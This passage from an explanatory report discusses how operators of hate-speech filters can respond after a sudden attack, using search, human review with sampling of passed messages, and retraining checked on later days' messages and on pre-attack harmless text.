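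Training on recent text alone did little for the models that Ushio and Camacho-Collados tested. Search could work much better because it puts an explanation next to the message, so the model doesn't have to learn about the news during training. A fair test would compare the same filter with and without search on messages about one attack, using only pages that existed when each message was sent.

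### Adding human review

People can recognise a mourning slogan or a new insult after reading a few posts about an event, but the volume of messages makes it hard to check them all. In the worked example, the filter flags 29,680 messages on the day after the attack. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take 31 people working eight-hour shifts, up from 15 before the attack. Few companies have 16 more trained reviewers available, and even fewer have reviewers who read every language involved.

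Checking only flagged messages corrects false alarms but doesn't find hate speech the filter missed, so some reviewers should follow the sampling plan above. At 20 seconds a message, this would take about three and a half people one day. It is probably the best use of the first available reviewers, because their labels can also be used to set the threshold, find new terms and test a new policy.

When a chatbot's filter wrongly blocks a question, review comes too late to help the user who asked it, because users won't wait half an hour for a reply. Review can still prevent the same mistake for many later users.

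### Retraining

Retraining is the slowest response, but it may be the only one that enables a conventional classifier to recognise a new kind of hate in varied wording. The German newspaper study is the best evidence that recent labels help. However, its newer training data covered months of the pandemic, while an operator in the first week of a crisis has only a few days' worth.

Which messages people label matters as much as how many. The operator needs examples of hate that the filter passed, because training on flagged messages gives the classifier more examples of hate it already catches. Flagged messages are the quickest to label, however, and hate is rarest among passed messages. In the sampling plan above, 4,500 labels on passed messages yield about 95 hateful ones. That is above Microsoft's minimum of 50 for a custom category, but very few compared with the tens of thousands of examples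 used to train a good general classifier.

Justen and colleagues warn against the usual practice of testing the updated filter on a random part of the labelled data. Random test messages come from the same days as the training messages and repeat the same names and phrases, so the score will be too high. A better check is to train on messages from Monday to Thursday and test on Friday's. The operator should also test the new version on harmless messages from before the attack, because a classifier trained on a week of abuse against one group may have learned to flag the group's name.

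Retraining may also be unnecessary, as in the Italian study of AlBERTo, where a higher threshold would have had much the same effect. An operator can check for this by adjusting the old version's threshold until it has the same false positive rate as the retrained version on the latest messages, then comparing the two versions' recall.
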